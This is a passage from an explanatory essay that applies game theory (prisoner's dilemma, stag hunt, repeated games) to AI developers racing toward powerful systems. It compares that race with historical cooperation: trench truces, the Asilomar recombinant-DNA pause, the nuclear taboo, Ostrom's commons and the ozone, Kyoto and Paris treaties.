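All of these numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from data. The model assumes that the race has a single finishing line, that precautions always slow a team down, and that every team knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. It does show that teams can act recklessly even when the resulting disaster would hit them too. In the worst cases, they risk their own survival because they think losing to the rival would be just as bad.

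### When disaster would strike the racer too

Those who think AI developers can restrain themselves have a strong case. If an uncontrolled AI would kill its makers along with everyone else, no developer gains from being the only one to build it, and the temptation that defines a prisoner's dilemma disappears. Barrett argued more generally, in a paper on climate treaties, that when avoiding a catastrophe is worth enough to each country, countries need only coordinate, because the threat of catastrophe deters cheating.

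Restraint is also easier in AI because only a few companies in a few countries can build frontier systems, whereas the goods described in *Why cooperate?* depend on nearly 200 states. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that a large emitter such as China or the United States can determine whether the world crosses a climate threshold. Cutting its emissions is in its interest if it is confident that enough others will cut theirs. A leading AI developer can make the same kind of difference. In an experiment in Magdeburg, 18 of 20 groups of students who knew where the threshold was avoided disaster after a single exchange of unenforceable promises.

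Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies or laboratories, and all have said that AI could endanger humanity. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asks what would stop the four if they decided together that they wanted to pause. They have money, influence and access to almost anyone. She also asks whether China's leader would refuse to talk, whether he is beyond reason, or whether they have nothing he wants.

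Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could start the race it is supposed to win. In a stag hunt, this would be the worst mistake, with each side racing because it wrongly expects the other to.

Grace's questions show how often people say "arms race" without naming an obstacle. But they start from the assumption that the four leaders have already decided to pause, which removes most of the difficulty. A leader may think AI is dangerous and still believe his own company is the least likely to cause a disaster. That would give him a reason to stay ahead that is consistent with everything he has said in public. And even a firm agreement among the four would not bind other companies that could catch up.

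Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for caution. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list customers, courts and regulators as the usual sources of pressure to make products safe, but argue that this pressure is likely to be too weak for AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, as when a faulty car hits a pedestrian. Competition weakens caution further by making delay expensive.

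How much a company loses by not cutting corners depends on what it would gain by being first. Askell and colleagues concede that it may gain little, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also think AI development may be a race with no finishing line, in which a company with a long lead has less reason to cut corners.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if everyone cheats. The last four conditions correspond to the payoffs of the stag hunt, and trust is the probability p that the other side will cooperate. Changing any of these payoffs in the direction described lowers the trust that cooperation requires. Some of these changes are modest, such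 as sharing safety research so that a careful company falls less far behind.

Even developers who all want an agreement may disagree about which one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares them to two friends who want to go to a concert together, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Once they have agreed on a concert, neither gains by going to the other one. Until then, each may hold out for their favourite. Having to choose repeatedly can encourage this, because missing one concert matters little if it means getting one's way from then on. Similarly, a leading company would probably like to freeze development where it stands, while its rivals would like to catch up first.

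The Center on Long-Term Risk expects developers to reach agreement more easily while they don't know which of them an arrangement would favour. In the race model, not knowing who is ahead also reduces the danger, though for a different reason. In the Magdeburg experiments, not knowing where the danger begins had the opposite effect. Restraint would be easiest if developers knew a great deal about the hazard and very little about each other's progress, but tests of what a model can do reveal information about both.

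### The beliefs that decide between the two games

Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mainly on how likely they think a disaster is and how much they expect to gain by winning. Suppose holding back together is worth 1 to each of two developers, a disaster is worth 0, and winning a race safely is worth 1 + a. If only one races, the chance of disaster is q, so racing is worth (1 − q)(1 + a) to that developer on average. This is better than holding back together only if q is below a/(1 + a).

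| Extra value of winning over joint restraint | Racing against a restrained rival pays if the chance of disaster is |
|---|---|
| 10% | below 9% |
| 25% | below 20% |
| 100% | below 50% |
| 900% | below 90% |

Above these levels, the developers are in a stag hunt, and a reliable way to show that they have stopped may be enough for restraint. Below them, a developer does better by racing even if it knows its rival has stopped, so restraint requires different payoffs or the prospect of repeated dealings with the same rival.

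Each developer's decision to race depends on the chance of disaster it assigns to its own project. Someone who thinks AI has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, but only 5 percent if his own careful team builds it, will race even if winning is only 10 percent better than joint restraint. Someone who expects to rule the world by winning may accept almost any risk. If a rival government's leaders think the dangers are imaginary, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if everyone else sees a stag hunt.

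Perhaps the best answer to Grace is that restraint is a weakest-link problem, because every developer that could cause a catastrophe alone has to believe that the danger is large enough compared with the prize. If each of four developers independently has a 90 percent chance of believing this, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent. With ten developers, it is about 35 percent.

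## Cooperation that arises without a treaty

When players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, each can respond to a defection in a later round. Reciprocity, or treating others as they have treated you, can then make cooperation worthwhile even for players who care only about themselves. People who expect rival states to hold back from a dangerous technology without a treaty usually have this mechanism in mind.

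### How much the future must count

Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Each follows a strategy called Grim, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. The weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, w, is below 1 because governments care less about later gains and because the dealings may end. If a government values next year's gain at 80 percent of this year's, and there is a 90 percent chance that the dealings continue next year, w is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

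Permanent cooperation is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both by 1 − w shows that cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which means

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cooperating yields 7.5 and defecting 6.5 when w is 0.6, but when w falls to 0.4, cooperating yields 5 and defecting about 5.7.

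The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they know, both defect in that round because neither can be punished later. Nothing they do in the round before can then change the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) therefore argues that cooperation among egoists depends on uncertainty about when the game will end.

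Even when w is high enough, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, since two players who always defect also have no reason to change. With w at 0.9, two Grim players get 30 each over the whole game and two constant defectors get 10 each. If a Grim player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 14 and the Grim player gets 9. These payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game where each player's choice depends on trust. To choose Grim, a player needs to be at least 50 percent sure that the other will too when w is 0.6, 20 percent sure when it is 0.75, and about 6 percent sure when it is 0.9.

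### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Fourteen people entered, and the psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with the simplest program, Tit for Tat. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, some from readers of home computer magazines. Tit for Tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first time.

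Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won because both players scored well in its matches, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. But the result depended on which programs entered. In a field of constant defectors, Tit for Tat would have come last because it would have lost the first round of every match. It also requires a higher w than Grim does to sustain cooperation, because a player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating. With these payoffs, alternating is unprofitable only if w is at least two thirds.

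### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers in the First World War practised reciprocity with people they had orders to kill. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* describes this by drawing on letters and diaries that the sociologist Tony Ashworth gathered from almost all of Britain's 57 divisions. Battalions of about a thousand men faced each other across 100 to 400 yards. Some of the first lulls in the fighting came after dark, when both sides were fetching their rations. Others began in heavy rain and continued after the weather improved.

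Commanders punished open truces, so soldiers found ways to keep truces without talking to the enemy. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show their accuracy. When one side broke a truce, the other often retaliated two or three times over. When a battalion left the line, it explained the local arrangements to the next one. Such truces lasted from a few minutes to several months, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*.

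Headquarters could not tell which soldiers were aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled. Then the British command began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which nobody could fake because they produced prisoners or casualties. The raids set off revenge that neither side could contain, and the truces collapsed. The generals did not want to preserve the truces because they thought Germany would run out of men first, so they saw equal losses as a gain.

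The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing on the political science site Good Authority, denies that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who fired exposed himself and gained very little, so holding fire may have been best for him even in the short run. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that soldiers did occasionally attack and retaliate without the fighting escalating, which does not fit two players of Tit for Tat. Axelrod's explanation is that many shots missed and that the side that attacked first usually did not respond to the retaliation. Gelman's objection is more damaging because, if he is right, the truces are poor evidence that reciprocity can restrain a state that would gain by attacking.

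### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set w exactly. If a computer has a 25 percent chance of ending the game after each round, w is 0.75. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants, most of whom played many such games for money. By the seventh game, 14 percent of players cooperated in the first round when w was below the threshold, compared with 49 percent when it was above. The gap was only half as large in the first game, so people needed experience to see that repetition made cooperation possible.

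Half of the players still defected where cooperation could have lasted. Much depended on what a player would lose by cooperating alone. In one experiment, w was 0.75 and the temptation to defect was the same as with the payoffs above, but a lone cooperator lost far more, as if S were −15 instead of 0. The formula still gives a threshold of 0.5 because it does not contain S. But a player now had to be 80 percent sure that the other would cooperate before cooperating made sense, and almost nobody cooperated.

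States face losses of that kind more often over weapons than over trade. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm. Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* uses a similar contrast to explain why states have built many more rules for commerce than for security. A country that keeps its tariffs low while a partner cheats loses some sales and can respond next year, but a country that has disarmed may not get the chance to respond.

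The experiments do support the optimists' view that selfish players can sustain cooperation under the right conditions. When one team asked players why they had cooperated, most said they wanted to earn as many points as possible in the long run. In games where cooperation could last, players' generosity in other games did not predict whether they would cooperate.

### Where reciprocity breaks down

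Small changes to the game can raise the required weight considerably. The table uses the same payoffs and assumes that a player who gains a permanent win by cheating gets 5 in every later round.

| Situation | Lowest w at which cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The other side responds after one round | 0.50 |
| Cheating stays hidden for five rounds | 0.87 |
| Cheating has a 25 percent chance of permanent victory | 0.67 |
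| Cheating has a 50 percent chance of permanent victory | None below 1 |

Cooperation can arise even when players cannot fully see each other's moves. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, players saw only an unreliable signal of what the other had done. When the signal was right 90 percent of the time, 78 percent of players opened by cooperating. When it was right 60 percent of the time, 44 percent did, about the share expected if they had met only once.

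Mistakes are dangerous for Grim players, who never forgive a defection. If two Grim players each defect by accident in 5 percent of rounds, they have only a 36 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without a breakdown. But when experimenters reversed one choice in eight at random, many players adapted by waiting for two or three defections before they retaliated, and they kept cooperating about as much as before.

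Tit for Tat can also fail when a defection comes from someone the other side does not control, according to a summary on adambrown.info of Kenneth Oye's work. In one trench, a German climbed onto the parapet after a salvo to apologise for the "damned Prussian artillery". Governments face the same problem when laboratories and companies act outside their control.

In larger groups it is harder to punish one cheat without punishing everyone. In a typical public goods experiment, four people decide how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. They pay in about half their money at first, and contributions then fall from round to round. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that this pattern is remarkably consistent across cultures. But larger groups do not always cooperate less. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*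 (2014) finds that they cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma for many players but more in a public goods game where each extra member adds to what everyone can gain.

Knowing who cheated helps cooperation a great deal. In groups of four whose members could see everyone's record, 89 percent cooperated with a new partner who had just cooperated with somebody else, and 62 percent with one who had just defected. When players in groups of six or fourteen could not identify each other, they soon cooperated no more than strangers who meet once. States are few and know each other well, so they have an advantage as long as they can tell who was responsible for what happened.

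Reciprocity cannot sustain cooperation if one win would end the game, since the loser could no longer retaliate. Those who expect the first state with superintelligence to take over the world believe that AI is such a game. If they are right, the great powers' long experience of reciprocity gives little reassurance. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and Keohane argue that whether reciprocity works depends partly on the institutions within which states negotiate.

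### Standards that enforce themselves

Technical standards need less than this. A telegraph administration that dropped Morse code would have cut itself off, without its neighbours having to notice, agree or retaliate. Likewise, computers on the internet exchange data by a set of rules called TCP/IP, and a network that uses other rules cannot reach the rest.

People still had to write these rules and keep changing them. The telegraph states met again in Vienna in 1868, Rome in 1871 and St Petersburg in 1875. The American military paid for the research that produced TCP/IP, and the Defense Department ordered its own network to switch to it on 1 January 1983. Since 1986, volunteers and company engineers have worked on the protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has published thousands of documents but cannot compel anyone to follow them.

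Self-enforcing standards are also hard to replace with better ones. Engineers knew by the early 1990s that the internet would run out of addresses, and they published a new version of the Internet Protocol, IPv6, in 1995. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users connected to it over IPv6, because a network that switched early gained little until others switched too.

Sharing a common format does not make networks careful either. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and for a long time most accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route. The announcement spread abroad, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. Engineers had already proposed ways to check such announcements, but a network that pays for the checks mostly protects others. Networks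 keep using the common format because they want to be connected, but that gives them much less reason to invest in safety, which is an externality.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists provide a better example of restraint in response to danger. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some colleagues worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes that cause cancer. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg met in April 1974. According to *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an international meeting, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

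Berg's group published its appeal in Science on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* says only that it was "widely accepted". Nobody can be certain that every laboratory complied, because no inspectors visited them.

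In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California. Most of them agreed that the work should resume under strict safeguards, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. Self-restraint alone had therefore lasted about seven months before scientists began to replace it with written rules. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to the NIH guidelines of 1976. Researchers who broke these guidelines could lose their grants.

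The biologists' situation met the condition for repeated games unusually well. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other. Scientists get credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the result or reveal the violation by publishing it. They would also have needed the same colleagues to review their papers and grants for years afterwards. Someone who kept the pause while a rival broke it might lose a discovery, but that would hardly end a career. Many biologists also feared that legislators would step in if scientists did nothing.

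Even so, restraint weakened as the potential rewards grew. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used genetic material the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results.

Asilomar is a poor guide to what governments will do. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new techniques. The programme's scientists did not need to publish, its money did not come from the NIH, and the Soviet government believed that the United States was secretly building a programme too.

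### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons

The most impressive case of restraint without a binding rule involves nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, although no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain this. The United States fought enemies without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq and did not use its own, even though it accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam. She finds that officials often treated nuclear use as unthinkable or politically ruinous. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the taboo would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was limiting his options.

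Sceptics explain the same cases differently. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam. Bombing jungle trails with nuclear weapons would have achieved little, and a first use might have encouraged other countries to use them too. In a 2013 survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, and about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed. Ordinary people, at least, seem to accept the use of nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

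Deterrence is enough to explain the restraint between the superpowers, so those decades are not evidence of what the norm added. Tannenwald's cases are better evidence that it mattered, but they are also the cases in which leaders could expect to gain the least from using the weapons. The norm probably made a difference at the margin, by making leaders require a much stronger reason to use these weapons than any other.

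Nuclear non-use also has features that few technology risks share. Everybody can tell when a state has broken the rule, and usually which state it was. The rule also allows states to prepare for the act it forbids, and the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads while it held. A similar norm against releasing an engineered virus would not prevent accidents at careless laboratories.

### Rules without a ruler

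The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that some groups had shared a resource for centuries without ruining it, even though no government had taken control of it or divided it up. Many people had assumed this was impossible. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 bars villagers from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Villagers elect an official who can fine offenders and keep half the money.

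In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fought over the best fishing spots. It took them roughly ten years of trial and error to find a solution. Each September they list the spots and draw lots for them, and then every boat moves along by one spot each day, so all of them get a turn at the good ones. Monitoring takes almost no effort, because a fisher who finds someone in his spot sees the cheating at once and has a strong reason to object.

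Ostrom's successful groups knew who was entitled to use the resource and gave users a say in the rules. Monitors who answered to the users tracked what everyone took, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Groups without these features often failed. At Bodrum, further along the same coast, larger boats and newcomers multiplied, and the fishers never agreed on common rules.

The villagers and fishers Ostrom studied built their cooperation deliberately. Nobody imposed it on them, but they designed their rules, paid for monitoring and punished each other. Advocates of spontaneous order often cite Ostrom, who refuted the claim that cooperation needs a central authority, but her cases do not show cooperation arising by itself. States are in roughly the position of the Alanya fishers because they have no government above them. Ostrom's evidence gives them reason to think they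 can govern a shared danger themselves, but only if they too make rules, punish violations and have monitors who can see what the others are doing.

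## How a treaty can make joining pay: the ozone agreement

The villagers of Törbel can fine a neighbour who breaks the pasture rules, and he cannot easily leave the village to escape. A state, however, can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually leave one it has signed, so a treaty holds only if each member does better inside it than outside. Around 1990, economists began to model how many members such a treaty can keep (Finus 2008), and their first results were pessimistic.

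### Why a coalition stops at four

In the earlier example of ten states with biological laboratories, inspection costs a state 1 and brings 0.3 to every state. Suppose some of them form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group, while the others each act in their own interest. The coalition needs at least four members before it inspects, because three gain only 0.9 between them from an inspection that costs 1, while four gain 1.2.

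None of the four wants to leave. Each gains 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and if one left, the other three would stop inspecting and it would get nothing. But a fifth state prefers to stay out. It gets 1.2 without inspecting, and would get only 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 by joining. So the coalition stays at four, and the ten states together gain 8 instead of the 20 they would gain if all ten inspected.

The result changes with the value of each inspection, though in an unhelpful direction.

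| Benefit of one inspection to each state | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain if all ten inspect | Total gain with the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

When an inspection is worth more, a coalition needs fewer members before it acts, and more states can safely stay out. Karp (2018) notes this result in several early models, where large and effective agreements failed to form, especially when the potential gains were large. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two more elaborate models and found that treaties achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share a resource.

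States nevertheless sign large treaties. Karp cites a list of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements. Many may be shallow, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, includes every state in the world and has almost eliminated the chemicals it was created to control. Osmani and Tol point out that the basic model cannot explain this treaty.

That model leaves out penalties. Once a coalition is active, an outsider that joins gives up 1 and gains an extra 0.3, a net loss of 0.7 however many members there are. If the members threaten every state that stays out with a penalty above 0.7, each outsider does better by joining. All ten then inspect, each gains 2, and the members never have to impose the penalty. But the outsiders have to believe the threat, and they may not if carrying it out would also hurt the members.

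A ban on trade with non-members hurts them more as the treaty gains members. Suppose there are ten states, and an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that stops trading with it. With four members, an outsider loses 0.4, which is too little to make a fifth state join, but with eight members it loses 0.8, which is enough to bring in the last two. The treaty can therefore end up with four members or all ten, depending on how many start together.

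Members can also pay others to join. When a fifth state joins the first four, the four gain 1.2 in total and the fifth loses 0.7, so if the four paid it 0.8, all five would be better off. But each of the four would rather receive such a payment than make one. Payments work best when some states have so much more to gain than the rest that everyone knows who will pay.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

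In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because these chemicals hardly react with anything near the ground. This stability also lets CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

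The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did much the same. In March 1985 about twenty states signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to do research and share information but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 percent since the mid-1970s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists were still arguing about its cause when 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

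The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It would take effect only after at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government risked making cuts with only a few others. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years.

The treaty imposed a trade ban on countries that did not join. Members agreed to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from these outsiders a year after the treaty took effect, and to stop exporting the chemicals to them from 1993. Members later extended the ban to refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods that contained CFCs. An outsider could avoid the ban by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits. The ban also discouraged companies from moving production to countries that did not limit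 the chemicals.

China and India did not sign in 1987. Both expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and both argued that rich countries had caused the damage. In London in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They gave it $160 million for three years and agreed to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

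The treaty also made it easy for members to revise its limits. Panels of experts report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Many of the technology experts worked for companies that used the chemicals and could say which uses had an alternative. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs, or skip the cleaning. Members can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. The new limit binds every member without another round of ratification. Members turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years after that decision they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

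Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. The most important is the Kigali Amendment of 2016 on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), industrial countries must cut them by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 percent in the 2040s. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

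### What the parties have achieved

The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty's parties, reports that they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen since 2000 by about a third of the way to its level before the ozone hole appeared. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year and may revise these dates.

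The weather affects the ozone hole too much for any one year to show whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the least severe in over two decades. The 2026 hole was the largest in ten years because of an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). It covered 10.5 million square miles, and an American ozone researcher quoted there estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000. The article puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did.

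The ozone layer's recovery is delayed partly because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their findings that such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6 percent now escapes, and that the ozone layer outside the polar regions could recover about seven years later as a result.

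Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising for several years, although governments reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and emissions fell again. A similar gap between reports and measurements now exists for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of chemical plants. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties meeting in Kigali in November 2026 encouraged governments to share HFC-23 measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, but did not agree on new monitoring stations or on illegal trade.

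The treaty's technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. That is also less than the previous three-year budget, which KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports was a record $965 million. If developing countries start missing their HFC targets in the next few years, that would be evidence of how much the fund had helped them comply.

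### Whether self-interest would have been enough

Some economists think the ozone treaty mostly required its main members to do what they would have done anyway. In 1988 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the long-term value of CFC controls to Americans, chiefly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States cut alone, the benefits came to $1,373 billion and the costs to $21 billion. If the other parties cut as well, the benefits rose to $3,575 billion at the same cost. Cutting alone would have been worth the cost even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, so by these figures the United States did not face the dilemma of the ten imaginary states.

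Producers had less to fear from regulation than their earlier resistance suggested. DuPont, the largest, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. If it held patents on the new chemicals, it could expect to earn more from them than from CFCs, which anyone could make. American companies had lost most of their spray can business in 1978 and wanted any further rules to bind their European competitors too.

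James Murdoch and Todd Sandler developed this argument furthest in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997). They found that many countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the protocol yet required. Richer countries tended to cut more, as one would expect if each country was cutting as much as it wanted for its own protection.

But most of those cuts came after governments had begun negotiating limits, and companies that expect a ban start cutting before it takes effect. The substitutes also depended on regulation. They cost more than CFCs, and DuPont had wound down its research on them in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. Not all other governments shared the American view. The European Community, whose members exported much of their CFC output, first wanted to cap production close to existing capacity.

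The self-interest argument is weakest for poorer countries. In 1986 developing countries accounted for about 15 percent of the world's CFC use. If every industrial country had stopped using CFCs and use elsewhere had grown by 10 percent a year, global use would have returned to its 1986 level in about twenty years. Self-interest can explain why the United States cut its own emissions, and perhaps why most rich countries soon followed, but it does not explain why China closed its CFC factories.

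### Separating the ban from the money

The best evidence that the trade ban worked comes from places that received no money. Taiwan could not join the treaty or draw on the fund because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state. It kept to the limits anyway, since its exporters of electronics and appliances would otherwise have faced the ban. South Korea, another large exporter, joined in 1992 and did not seek help from the fund.

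China and India are the best evidence that the fund persuaded countries to join. Both refused while the treaty offered only a delay and the threat of a trade ban, and both joined soon after the members offered money. Because their home markets were large, they had less to lose from a ban than Taiwan or South Korea did. Paying was also an easy decision for the donors. By the EPA's figures, worldwide cuts were worth about $2.2 trillion more to Americans than cuts by the United States alone, so the United States could have paid for the whole fund many times over.

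These cases still don't show how much each measure contributed. China and India joined after the fund was created but also just before the ban on exports to outsiders took effect, and either could have hastened their decisions. The ten-year delay made joining easy for small countries, whatever they thought of the other two measures. The fund's effects are also easier to document than the ban's, because there are records of closed plants and retrained technicians, while a threat that works doesn't show up in trade figures. Most likely, exporters joined mainly because of the ban and large poor countries mainly because of the money, and neither measure alone would have brought in everyone.

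### Kyoto and Paris

Like the ozone treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed a framework convention and set binding targets for industrial countries, which were to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. But it gave developing countries no targets, whereas the ozone treaty had only given them more time. It also had no penalty for staying out, and only a weak one for members that missed their targets. They had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, but they could bargain for an easier target in that period or refuse to take one. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty.

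The incentives to join Kyoto were also far worse than those for ozone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the EPA's ozone figures with estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later research has raised the estimated damage from warming considerably, but the benefit to the United States would have to be 27 times as large to cover its costs. It would have been hard for even an ideal penalty clause to make up that difference.

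The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up on binding targets. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to offer more every five years, but faces no penalty if it fails. Joining requires almost nothing of a country, so almost every country joined. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the latest United Nations figures, which show that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries kept all their pledges. The pledges would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, but returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century would require a 45 percent reduction. The United States has left the agreement, and Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country.

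The Paris Agreement may have done more than these figures show, since nobody knows what governments would have done without it. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that renewable power capacity has grown three times as fast since 2015 as people then expected, and solar power seven times as fast. Cheap solar panels make it less expensive for a country to cut carbon emissions for its own reasons, as substitutes did for CFCs. But Chinese industrial policy caused much of the fall in panel prices, so the agreement deserves only part of the credit.

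### Why carbon is harder to punish

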